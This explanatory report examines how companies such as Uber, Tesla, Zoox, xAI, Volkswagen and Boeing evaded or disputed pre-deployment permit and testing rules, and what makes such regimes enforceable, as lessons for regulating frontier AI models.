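# How Developers Evade Pre-Deployment Testing Rules and What Makes Permit Regimes Enforceable

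## What is a permit regime, and what does enforcing one require?

A permit regime is a system in which a developer may not test or deploy a product until a regulator has given permission, which the regulator can later limit or withdraw. Governments run such regimes for new medicines, aircraft designs, the exhaust emissions of new cars, satellites and, in some places, self-driving cars. They are meant to ensure that someone outside the company examines a product before it reaches the public. Developers have reasons to avoid this review, since testing takes time and a refusal can keep a product off the market. Some have argued that the rules did not apply to them, hidden how their products behaved, or moved to places with lighter rules. Anyone considering similar rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can learn from how regulators in older industries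 have dealt with these problems.

In a permit regime, a product stays off the market if the regulator does nothing, whereas self-certification, notification and liability all let it go ahead. Under self-certification, the developer declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator checks afterwards, if at all. American car makers, for example, certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards and then sell them. A duty to notify requires a developer to tell the regulator what it is doing, but not to wait for an answer. Liability leaves the developer free to act but makes it pay if someone gets hurt and a court holds it responsible.

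### California's rules for self-driving cars

California passed a law on self-driving cars in 2012 and left the details to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which adopted the latest version of its rules on 28 April 2026. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing, a manufacturer may not test an autonomous vehicle on public roads unless it has applied for a permit, the DMV has issued one, and the permit is in force.

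The rules cover levels 3 to 5 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body. A level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions while a person in the driver's seat stands ready to take over. A level 4 system needs no such person in the conditions its maker designed it for, and a level 5 system can drive by itself in any conditions. Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while the driver keeps watching the road, need no permit.

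A company that wants to run driverless cars commercially has to go through the stages in order. For light vehicles they look like this:

| Stage | Person in the driver's seat | Public-road test miles before applying | Where the car may drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Always | None | Any public road in the state |
| Driverless testing | Not required | 50,000 with a safety driver | Approved areas and conditions only |
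| Driverless deployment | Not required | A further 50,000 without a driver | Approved areas and conditions only |

A safety driver is a person in a test car whose job is to take over when needed. The DMV requires safety drivers to have held a valid licence for three years and to have gone ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence. The company must also test the car under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads before taking it on a public road.

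Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a car that still needs a person in the driver's seat can qualify for deployment after 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, so its maker can skip driverless testing. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the rules, lists a requirement of 500,000 miles in each testing phase for heavy vehicles, including trucks.

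California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) traces the 50,000-mile threshold to the testing data of companies that had already applied for driverless testing and won approval, not to a calculation of risk. The threshold is a fairly low minimum for experience. American drivers cover tens of millions of miles for each death on the road, so 50,000 miles without incident are almost no evidence about fatal crashes. The DMV wrote that it would not rely on the threshold alone and would judge each application as a whole.

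The permit decision therefore depends heavily on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. California's DMV lists 14 elements that the argument must address, including cybersecurity, remote operations and the company's response to crashes, and it may consult outside experts. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company need only describe how its evidence supports the case, because the full material may be "highly technical and voluminous". Reviewers can ask for more, but they start with the company's own account. The DMV also declined to impose a single standard because no overarching one exists for automated driving.

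A permit also covers only a particular way of operating. A company with a driverless testing permit needs fresh approval for seven kinds of change, including a new area, a new type of road, and a top speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one. New software is not one of the seven. The DMV records the software version when a company applies, but because versions change so often, it treats the record as showing only what was in use at that time. It can compare versions after an incident, but by the second year of a permit the system on the road may differ a good deal from the one it reviewed.

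### Who controls what

The DMV decides whether a self-driving car may be on a public road. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousine firms and other passenger carriers, decides whether the car may carry paying passengers. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, companies in its pilot programmes must hold the matching DMV testing permit and may not charge for rides. The pilot with a safety driver also bans shared rides between strangers (CPUC, 2022). In November 2020, the commission announced a decision allowing fares for companies that hold both a CPUC carrier permit and a DMV deployment permit (CPUC, 2020). A robotaxi business thus needs approval from two state agencies, and losing the DMV permit removes the basis for the CPUC permit.

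The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the vehicle itself. It sets safety standards, leaves manufacturers to certify their own compliance, and takes reports of defects. It has no equivalent of California's safety case. Lawyers at the firm Covington write on Inside Global Tech that NHTSA has invited companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but neither approves nor comments on them. Companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products. The lawyers also note that some of California's new design requirements, such as a cabin light that shows when the system is driving, may intrude on federal authority and so be open to challenge.

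In practice, the types of regulation overlap even within the DMV's permit. The company itself certifies that its car meets the federal standards and can drive without a human. Before driverless testing, it notifies local authorities in writing but does not need their consent. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, because liability does little for an injured person if the start-up responsible can't pay.

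### The chain that enforcement needs

A permit requirement does not restrain a company that can ignore it at a profit. For enforcement to work, five things have to hold together:

1. The rule covers the activity.
2. The regulator learns what happened.
3. The regulator can prove a breach.
4. The regulator has a sanction that costs the firm more than the breach gains.
5. The regulator is willing to use it.

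One missing link is enough to break the chain, and a company looking for a way out needs to find only one.

California's rules show how a regulator can define which cars a permit regime covers. A car counts as autonomous if its maker designed it "with the goal of" operating at level 3 or above, even if a person sits in the car to monitor it. In deciding whether a car qualifies, the California DMV may consider any relevant information, including the company's own demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage. If a company calls its product driver assistance in a letter but shows it driving alone in a video, the DMV can use the video as evidence against the company.

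Learning what happened is harder, because most of the information is initially held by the company. The DMV depends largely on reports that companies must file, which since the 2026 rules include data on system failures and stranded cars. To preserve evidence, it requires each test car to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in a form that nobody can overwrite, and the company must keep the data for three years. The department can also suspend a permit because a company failed to answer a request for information. This power is useful because the regulator only has to prove that the company didn't answer and doesn't have to reconstruct the event itself.

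Of the things enforcement requires, officials' willingness to act is the one that the wording of the rules can influence least. For most breaches, the DMV "may" suspend or revoke a permit, so officials must weigh the safety risk against the disruption and a possible legal fight.

### When does a breach pay?

The size of the sanction is the one link that is easy to calculate. The standard way of thinking about it comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), in which the economist Gary Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it applies fairly easily to companies.

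Take a firm that cares only about its average financial result. Let G be its gain from a breach, p the chance that the regulator catches and punishes it, and F the penalty in that case. The firm gets G either way and pays F with probability p, so on average it ends up with G − pF. The breach pays when

G > p × F

and to deter it the regulator needs a penalty larger than G ÷ p.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company gains $5 million by launching before it has permission, and that p is 0.5. The penalty must exceed $10 million to deter the company. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, which leaves the company $4.5 million ahead. Better detection would not make this fine a deterrent, because even a company certain to pay it would come out $4 million ahead. Now suppose the regulator instead halts the company's operations for 30 days, at a cost to the company of $1 million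 a day. The expected cost is 0.5 × $30 million, or $15 million, which is more than the company gains by launching early. The same is true of any halt longer than ten days.

The p in this formula combines four conditions. A firm pays only if the rule turns out to cover it, the regulator finds out about the violation, the proof holds up, and officials decide to act. If each of those has a 0.8 chance given the ones before it, p is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the penalty has to exceed roughly $12 million. A company can lower p by denying coverage or hiding evidence, and as p gets close to zero, no realistic F is large enough to make up for it.

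Becker's model also includes the cost of enforcement. Catching more offenders takes more inspectors and court time, so at some point it is cheaper to tolerate the remaining breaches than to pursue them. Writing a very large fine, F, into the statute is a tempting way to save money by accepting a lower probability of punishment, p, but it may not deter as well as the formula implies. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects offending more than changing its severity. A company also cannot pay more than it has. A start-up with $8 million in the bank will not be deterred any more by a $100 million fine than by a $10 million one, though it may care a great deal about keeping a permit it needs to stay in business.

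The condition simplifies in other ways too. Executives rarely know p, a scandal can cost more than the official penalty, and many firms comply because their staff think they should. Still, it is a good first check on any proposed sanction.

### The pyramid of sanctions

Regulators are also reluctant to use an enormous F once they have it. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of graded sanctions in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), partly to address this problem. The regulator starts with persuasion, where most enforcement takes place. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the regulator escalates to warning letters, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. It moves back down when the firm cooperates. Revocation matters even if the regulator rarely uses it, because a firm that receives a warning letter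 knows that harsher sanctions can follow.

A regulator whose only sanction is closing a company is in a weak position. Closing a company over a late report or a modest breach looks disproportionate to courts and politicians, and it hurts employees and customers who did nothing wrong. So the regulator closes companies only in the worst cases, and firms learn to expect that.

Officials' reluctance to use a severe sanction lowers p. In the earlier example, a 30-day stop costs the company $30 million. If the regulator has a 0.5 chance of discovering and proving the breach, but officials order the stop in only one proven case out of ten, p drops to 0.05. The expected penalty is then $1.5 million, and the $5 million breach is profitable again. A milder order might take half the fleet off the road for 24 days, costing the company $500,000 a day, or $12 million in total. If officials are willing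 to issue that order in every proven case, the expected penalty is $6 million, so the weaker sanction deters more and the breach loses money.

In its 2025 reasons, California's DMV described its existing authority as allowing "only a complete cessation of operation on public roads". The 2026 rules added targeted restrictions as a lesser sanction. These limit such things as fleet size or hours and leave the rest of the operation running.

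Climbing the pyramid step by step assumes that regulator and firm will deal with each other repeatedly, and that the early breaches are survivable. The first assumption fails when a company can make its whole gain from one premature launch, and the second fails when a single failure could kill people. In the second case, the DMV's rules require officials to suspend, revoke or restrict a permit at once if they find an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The pyramid's lower steps also depend on the firm believing that the regulator will go further, because a warning letter costs the firm nothing and a small fine may cost less than the breach earned.

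## How do developers argue that a rule does not cover them?

Every permit regime has a trigger, the condition that brings a developer, product or event under the rule. For self-driving cars in California the trigger is a level of automation, for AI models it is often an amount of training compute, and for an engine it can be whether the machine stays in one place. Evasion by definition means openly doing what the rule appears to forbid while claiming that the rule describes something else. The regulator can see everything the developer does and still be unable to punish it. The developer is sometimes right that the rule does not apply, which makes this kind of evasion harder to judge than cheating on a test.

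### Uber in San Francisco

In 2016, a company that wanted to test self-driving cars on California's roads needed a DMV permit, and the application cost $150. Twenty companies had one, including Google, Ford and Tesla, according to Fortune (2016). Uber had no permit, although people had seen its self-driving cars around San Francisco since at least September. In emails that The Verge obtained and Techyes republished, DMV officials repeatedly urged Uber to get a permit and offered to speed up the process. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, replied that its plans did not meet the legal definition of autonomous testing.

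Uber launched the service on Wednesday 14 December. Its software drove passengers around the city while a trained employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The same day, the DMV's chief counsel, Brian Soublet, wrote to Uber that the launch was illegal without a permit but would have been allowed with one (Transport Topics, *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*). Two days later, Levandowski told reporters on a call that Uber disagreed with the DMV's reading of the law (Fortune, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016), and the cars stayed on the road. He argued that they worked like Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. He also said that thousands of cars in the Bay Area already used this type of technology (Blum, *Uber's DMV showdown is a make or break for self-driving cars*, 2016).

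A video showed one of Uber's Volvos going through a red light outside the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art. *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* (Thanawala, 2016) reports that Uber said the incident showed why its cars needed constant human monitoring, and therefore why they needed no permit. This argument treats a car's poor driving as a reason not to regulate it.

On 21 December, a week after the launch, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of the 16 cars. Its director, Jean Shiomoto, promised at the same time to expedite a permit application, according to KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*. Uber turned the offer down and sent the cars to Arizona by truck the next morning. In March 2017 it said it would apply for the California permit after all (Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California*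 (2017)).

A permit cost only $150, but holders had to report every crash and every time a person took control during testing, and the state published the reports. Waymo, the self-driving company that Google created, had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010. Uber had been testing in Pittsburgh since September and did not have to release any crash data there. Thanawala points out that operating without a permit arguably gave Uber a competitive advantage.

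### What does "capability" mean?

The dispute was over the word "capability" in California's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle. In the wording Fortune quotes, the vehicle had to have the capability to drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Uber interpreted this as covering only cars that could already drive without a human. Its cars still needed one, so Uber argued that they were not autonomous.

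Uber's reading leaves almost nothing for the testing permit to cover. The law provided for test drivers who sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and take over if it fails. If a car that requires such a person is not autonomous, then no car that requires a test driver needs a testing permit, and the requirement would begin only after the developer had finished the risky part of its work. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021) that the legislature can't have meant to regulate an empty category.

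The DMV wanted permits for prototypes too. Smith offers a reading of "capability" that supports this. On this reading, a car under development can drive without a human but hasn't yet shown that it can do so safely, which is why a human is present. He compares it, imperfectly, to children who can drive a car but perhaps not safely.

This keeps the testing permit meaningful, but it could cover too much. A car with good lane-keeping and cruise control can also travel some distance with nobody watching the road, until something goes wrong. The DMV's regulations excluded driver-assistance systems that are "not capable" of driving without a human, which leaves open what "capable" means. To separate a prototype from an ordinary car with driver assistance, Smith looks at what the developer is trying to build. He distinguishes a system's functional level, which is what its developer thinks it can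 do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Uber's cars were functionally driver-assistance systems that the company hoped would eventually drive themselves.

No court decided which reading was correct. The DMV said it revoked the registrations because it had issued them improperly, since the cars were not properly marked as test vehicles. This took the cars off the road and avoided a lawsuit over the definition, but another company could still make Uber's argument.

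### Tesla's driver assistance

In 2016 Smith had thought Tesla was in a different position from Uber. Uber put its cars on the road to develop its technology, while Tesla owners drove theirs to get somewhere. Uber, unlike Tesla, also called its cars self-driving. Then, in late 2020, Tesla began giving selected drivers a test version of software it called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which could steer through city streets.

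Tesla told the DMV that the name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) did not describe the product. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that in a November 2020 letter Tesla listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. In December it wrote that FSD would remain a level 2 system after release to all customers.

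California DMV (2021) released notes of a call with Tesla on 9 March 2021. The pilot then had 824 vehicles, 71 of them driven by non-employees, and participants had driven more than 153,000 miles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been predicting level 5 automation by the end of the year. CJ Moore, speaking for Tesla's engineers, told the officials that this did not match "engineering reality". Moore said the system could not move to a higher level until drivers needed to intervene only about once every one or two million miles.

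That threshold is so demanding that a company that waited to reach it before applying for permission to test would already have done most of its testing. Moore also said that Tesla tracked each time the feature failed or a driver deactivated it, and described these events as "disengagements". The DMV uses the same word for when a self-driving system switches off, or a safety driver takes over, during a test. So Tesla was collecting, for its own engineers, much of the data that the state required permit holders to collect.

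The DMV accepted the classification. In April 2021 it wrote that Tesla would seek the appropriate permit if it developed features "characterized as SAE level 3 or higher". The letter does not specify who would classify the features, and in practice Tesla classified them itself.

Tesla already had a permit to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, but the level 2 label kept Full Self-Driving (FSD) outside it. According to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022), if the cars had been found to be autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose all their crashes on public roads, even those under manual control. Tesla would also have had to publish disengagement data, and its customers would have had to qualify as test drivers.

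Smith argued in 2021 that FSD should be treated as an automated driving system under test, not as driver assistance. Tesla had named the product for its goal and labeled it a "beta", and Musk had said that a public beta was necessary because the company could not test every configuration itself. Tesla's use of customers as drivers doesn't defeat the argument, because California law lets a manufacturer designate people other than employees as test drivers. Later versions of the SAE standard than the one the DMV then used also warn against classifying a feature as driver assistance merely because a human has to supervise it during road tests.

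The DMV said in January 2022 that it was re-examining the question, but its eventual case against Tesla was about how the company marketed Autopilot and FSD. The 2026 rules move towards Smith's position, since a design goal of level 3 or above is now enough for them to apply. Read literally, they could cover FSD, because Tesla has been open about wanting the software to drive alone. Applying them to cars that customers already own would be a much bigger step than applying them to 16 Volvos.

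Tesla's level 2 classification spares its ride-hailing service the CPUC's quarterly reports, but as long as Tesla uses it, the company has to pay a driver in every car. In July 2025 Tesla launched what it called a robotaxi service in the Bay Area, with human drivers using FSD. The service runs on the same kind of carrier permit as a limousine company. The CPUC stated that Tesla had neither received nor applied for approval to carry passengers autonomously, with or without a driver, according to San Jose Inside's *Tesla's Bay Area Employees-only 'Robotaxi' Rollout in Bay Area Has Human Driver*. In February 2026 a DMV spokesperson said that Tesla still held only its entry-level testing permit and had not applied for any others, according to The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). A month later a senior CPUC official confirmed that the service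 was not autonomous, as Electrek (2026) reports. Tesla has also opposed extending the quarterly reports to level 2 ride-hailing, which it called "burdensome".

### Zoox's missing steering wheel

Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, took the opposite approach and declared in 2022 that its vehicle already met federal safety standards. The vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and passengers sit facing each other. The standards assume in many places that a car has a driver who needs equipment like mirrors and windscreen wipers. A manufacturer whose design cannot meet a standard can ask NHTSA for an exemption, but Zoox declared compliance instead.

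Zoox self-certified its vehicles, so it did not have to wait for NHTSA's agreement. In February 2023 it began carrying employees on public streets in California under a DMV permit. NHTSA investigated the basis for the certification. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation without a penalty and granted Zoox an exemption for demonstration use, and Zoox agreed to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles complied with the standards.

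Zoox kept its vehicles but gave up the claim it had relied on to put them on the road. The settlement looks sensible as safety policy, since a vehicle without a driver has little use for a driver's mirror. It is less reassuring as a precedent, because a rival that had asked for an exemption first and waited for the answer would have lost more than two years of driving on public roads.

### xAI's mobile power plants

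Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, used a similar argument about electricity. Its first large data centre, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, needed more power than the grid could quickly supply, so from 2024 xAI brought in up to 35 gas turbines. It ran them without air permits, arguing that they were mobile and would not stay in one place for more than 364 days. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025. A local group and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, appealed, and the county's air pollution board voted six to one that December to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline.

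By then xAI was doing the same thing across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2, this time with the regulator's agreement. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI that the turbines would be exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs say each trailer load weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 14 feet tall and 100 feet long. But the federal definition, as quoted by DeSoto County News, treats a turbine as stationary if it is not "self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", which can include a turbine that arrives on a trailer but does not move while generating power.

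In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that turbines like these need permits before they run, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the plaintiffs. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the number at Southaven kept growing, from 18 to 57 by June.

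The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce it. No government agency sued. In June the Justice Department, with support from the Pentagon and Mississippi's governor, asked the judge to let it join the case and dismiss it. Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to let it end the suit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has the power to end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

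On 30 October Judge Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that this view did not bind the court. Under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, the plant was not a mobile source. State air plans become federally enforceable once the EPA approves them, so a state agency cannot waive them by letter. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in November the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site.

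The first turbines were installed around August 2025, so xAI operated under its definition for about 15 months before a judge rejected it. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation, and whether the breach was worthwhile for xAI may depend on how the court counts violations. If it counts one a day, the maximum penalty for a year of operation would be about $45 million, which is little for a company racing to train frontier models. If it counts each of the 27 turbines in the complaint separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion.

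### Which definitions held?

| Company | Its position | What the wording turned on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | A car that needs monitoring is not autonomous | What the car can do | Lost its registrations on another ground |
| Tesla | FSD is level 2 driver assistance | What the car can do, as Tesla classified it | DMV accepted the label |
| Zoox | The vehicle meets federal standards | Equipment and performance | Exemption, with the claim withdrawn |
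| xAI | Turbines on trailers are mobile | Whether the machine moves while working | Judge rejected the claim; liability undecided |

Only the turbine definition has led to a court ruling against the company. It is also the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a turbine moves while it runs. It is harder to check whether a car is "capable" of driving itself, because the answer depends on how well the car has to drive, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

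A definition based on the maker's purpose covers prototypes, which a capability test can miss. But companies choose how they describe their purpose. A more careful company than Tesla could build the same software, call it "city assist" and stop its executives from posting about its ambitions. California's 2026 rules guard against this by letting the DMV look beyond the company's label, but they are too new to know how they will hold up in court.

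The companies do have a good argument that vague rules penalize developers who build something new in good faith. Legislators write definitions around the products they know, so a company that builds something different has to guess how an official will classify it. A cautious company may drop a useful design or wait years while a competitor with a conventional product goes ahead. Uber's comparison with Autopilot had some merit, because in both cases a human watched software drive and took over when it failed. Parts of the standards Zoox faced made no sense for its vehicle.

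I think this argument excuses uncertainty better than it excuses going ahead regardless.

Uber knew the DMV's view before it launched, and it could have applied for the permit while disputing that it needed one. Zoox could have asked for the exemption it eventually accepted. xAI's case in Southaven is harder because the company asked the state regulator and got the answer it wanted in a letter. If Brown finds that xAI broke the law, she will have to decide how much that letter should reduce the penalty.

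## How have firms hidden a product's behaviour from regulators?

Uber and xAI operated openly and disputed the meaning of the rules' terms. Other firms have accepted that a rule applied to them, asked for permission, and got it by misleading the regulator about the product. Deception is riskier for the firm because a rigged test, unlike a misread definition, can't be an honest mistake. It is also harder to detect, since the firm's paperwork looks the same as a compliant firm's.

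### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Before a car maker can sell a new model in the United States, it needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA. California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own approval. A statement of facts that Volkswagen (VW) agreed with the Justice Department in 2017 shows how much the two agencies depended on the company. VW submitted its own test results, described the devices that could change how the emission controls worked, and signed the application. The tests took place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while staying in place. They followed published drive cycles, which set the car's speed from moment to moment, so VW's engineers knew exactly what a test would look like.

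A defeat device is a part or program that makes a product meet a standard under test conditions but violate it in ordinary use. Under American law, a control in a car counts as one if it weakens the emission control system in conditions drivers can expect, unless the maker can justify it, for example as protection against engine damage. The EPA does not certify cars that have a defeat device.

VW wanted to sell diesel cars in the US, where limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that aggravate asthma, became much stricter for the 2007 model year. VW managers concluded that they could not build an engine that met the new limit and still attracted enough buyers. Engineers borrowed an idea from software at Audi, a VW subsidiary. In May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that the function was "pure" cycle-beating (cheating on the emissions test) and that they could not use it in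 that form. That November, staff explained the software to the head of engine development, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

The software compared the car's movement with the published drive cycles and ran the emission controls fully only when they matched. Otherwise, it cut the controls back, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit.

In 2012 parts began to fail in VW customers' cars. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained the problem to two senior managers, one responsible for product safety, and both managers told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then reversed the default, so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test. They also had the software check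 the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests more reliably, because nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. VW later used maintenance visits to install this version in cars already on the road, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

Tests meant to show that diesel cars could be clean exposed the device instead. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hoped to use cars sold in America as proof for European legislators. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, it awarded their team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three of them: a VW Jetta, a VW Passat and a BMW.

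The team put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them around California in the spring of 2013. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it emitted about ten times that amount. When the two VWs took the standard test in CARB's laboratory, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams of NOx per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, both below the limit of 0.044.

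Some innocent explanations already looked unlikely. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests also began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than the cold engine at the start of the laboratory test, so this difference should have lowered the road results. But Thompson and colleagues did not allege cheating, and they cautioned that three cars were too few to support general conclusions.

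CARB and the EPA spent more than a year asking VW why its cars' emissions were high. VW's staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs. The agencies then threatened not to certify VW's 2016 models. They could withhold a certificate if VW had not convinced them, but they had to show why the emissions were high to penalise VW for cars it had already sold.

On 18 August 2015, VW managers approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB. The script was meant to get the 2016 cars approved without revealing the defeat device. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. On 3 September, the head of engine development admitted that VW had installed a defeat device, but gave the impression that he had only just learned of it. Meanwhile, employees in Germany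 deleted files that they expected to have to preserve.

The threat clearly mattered, since the 2016 certificates were the purpose of the meeting. But the managers responded by planning another lie, and the deception ended only because an employee disobeyed.

The same threat to withhold approval failed with Audi's larger 3.0-litre engines. These used less than the full dose of a urea solution that breaks down NOx, because full doses would have required a bigger tank and left less room in the boot. In January 2015 CARB said it would not approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the problem found in the smaller engines. Audi's employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB had road measurements that contradicted VW's explanations for the smaller engines, but it relied on Audi's answer for the larger ones.

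The first public notice, in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered about 482,000 cars. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the final number at about 590,000, with NOx up to 40 times the standard from the smaller engines and up to nine times from the larger ones. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, VW agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Earlier settlements over the cars on the road and the pollution came to $15.7 billion, which brings the total to $20 billion, or about $34,000 a car. Carder and colleagues note that VW settled an EPA case over defeat devices on four of its models for $120,000 in 1974.

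Prosecutors also charged six executives and employees, most of whom were in Germany. The fraud trials there were still going on when Brahmann (2026) reported in *VW-Dieselskandal* that nobody had settled who was responsible.

In April 2014, VW staff gave the manager responsible for product safety a presentation on the West Virginia results that included the potential fines per vehicle. The company hid the device for another 16 months before confessing. The prospect of a very large penalty may deter a firm from starting to cheat, but it also gives a firm that has already sold several hundred thousand rigged cars a strong reason to keep quiet.

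A week after the first notice, both agencies announced that they would screen cars for defeat devices. CARB's Richard Corey said the tests had raised serious concerns about more VW, Audi and Porsche models, according to the agencies' release, which ScienceBlog reprinted. In November, VW denied that the larger engines had forbidden software, but Audi conceded 17 days later that they did. VW's settlement required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment used to catch it, and EPA's *Other Documents and Reports* lists the results for 2017 and 2018. Carder and colleagues also suggested "surprise" drive cycles, or cycles that regulators would change periodically, so that engineers could not design for a known test.

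### Boeing and MCAS

When Boeing updates an aircraft, pilots who fly the older version need training on the differences. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, a unit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides how much. For the 737 MAX, the main choice was between Level B training, which pilots can generally do on a computer, and Level D, which requires a full flight simulator. The group publishes its decision in a report that also covers what American airlines must include in their manuals and training materials.

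Simulator time is expensive, so the decision affected how attractive the plane was to airlines. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply upwards. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The group left MCAS out of its 2017 report and settled on Level B training. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Boeing also left MCAS out of the manuals and the training, so most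 pilots did not know it existed before the first crash.

VW had to write software to deceive its regulator, while Boeing's pilots mainly had to leave an outdated description uncorrected. The robotaxi company Cruise later did something similar when it left out part of what happened in a 2023 crash. Omissions like these take little effort and are easy to pass off as oversights.

Many people blamed the FAA's practice of delegating certification work to manufacturers. A programme dating from 2005 lets authorised company employees do some of this work for the agency, and at Boeing they handled much of the review of the MAX. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in its review, to assess it independently.

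However, delegation does not explain the training decision very well, because the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which made it, was part of the FAA. Prosecutors also acknowledged that other Boeing employees had told the FAA officials assessing the plane's airworthiness about the wider speed range, so one part of the agency had information that another part needed. Delegation may have made this gap more likely by leaving fewer FAA staff with a view of the whole design, but taking the work back in-house would not by itself have put the two groups in touch.

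Two crashes exposed MCAS. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in a similar way on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Flight recorders showed that the software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The evidence of deception came from Boeing's internal messages, including a 2016 exchange in which one technical pilot told another that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Boeing gave this exchange to the Justice Department in early 2019, but the FAA did not see it until October.

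In January 2021 Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company meets certain conditions. According to PubKGroup, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the families of the 346 people who died, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about a tenth of the total. In the agreement, the Justice Department gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure because the company had not reported the offence in time.

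The case then went on for almost five more years:

- In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme against fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*.
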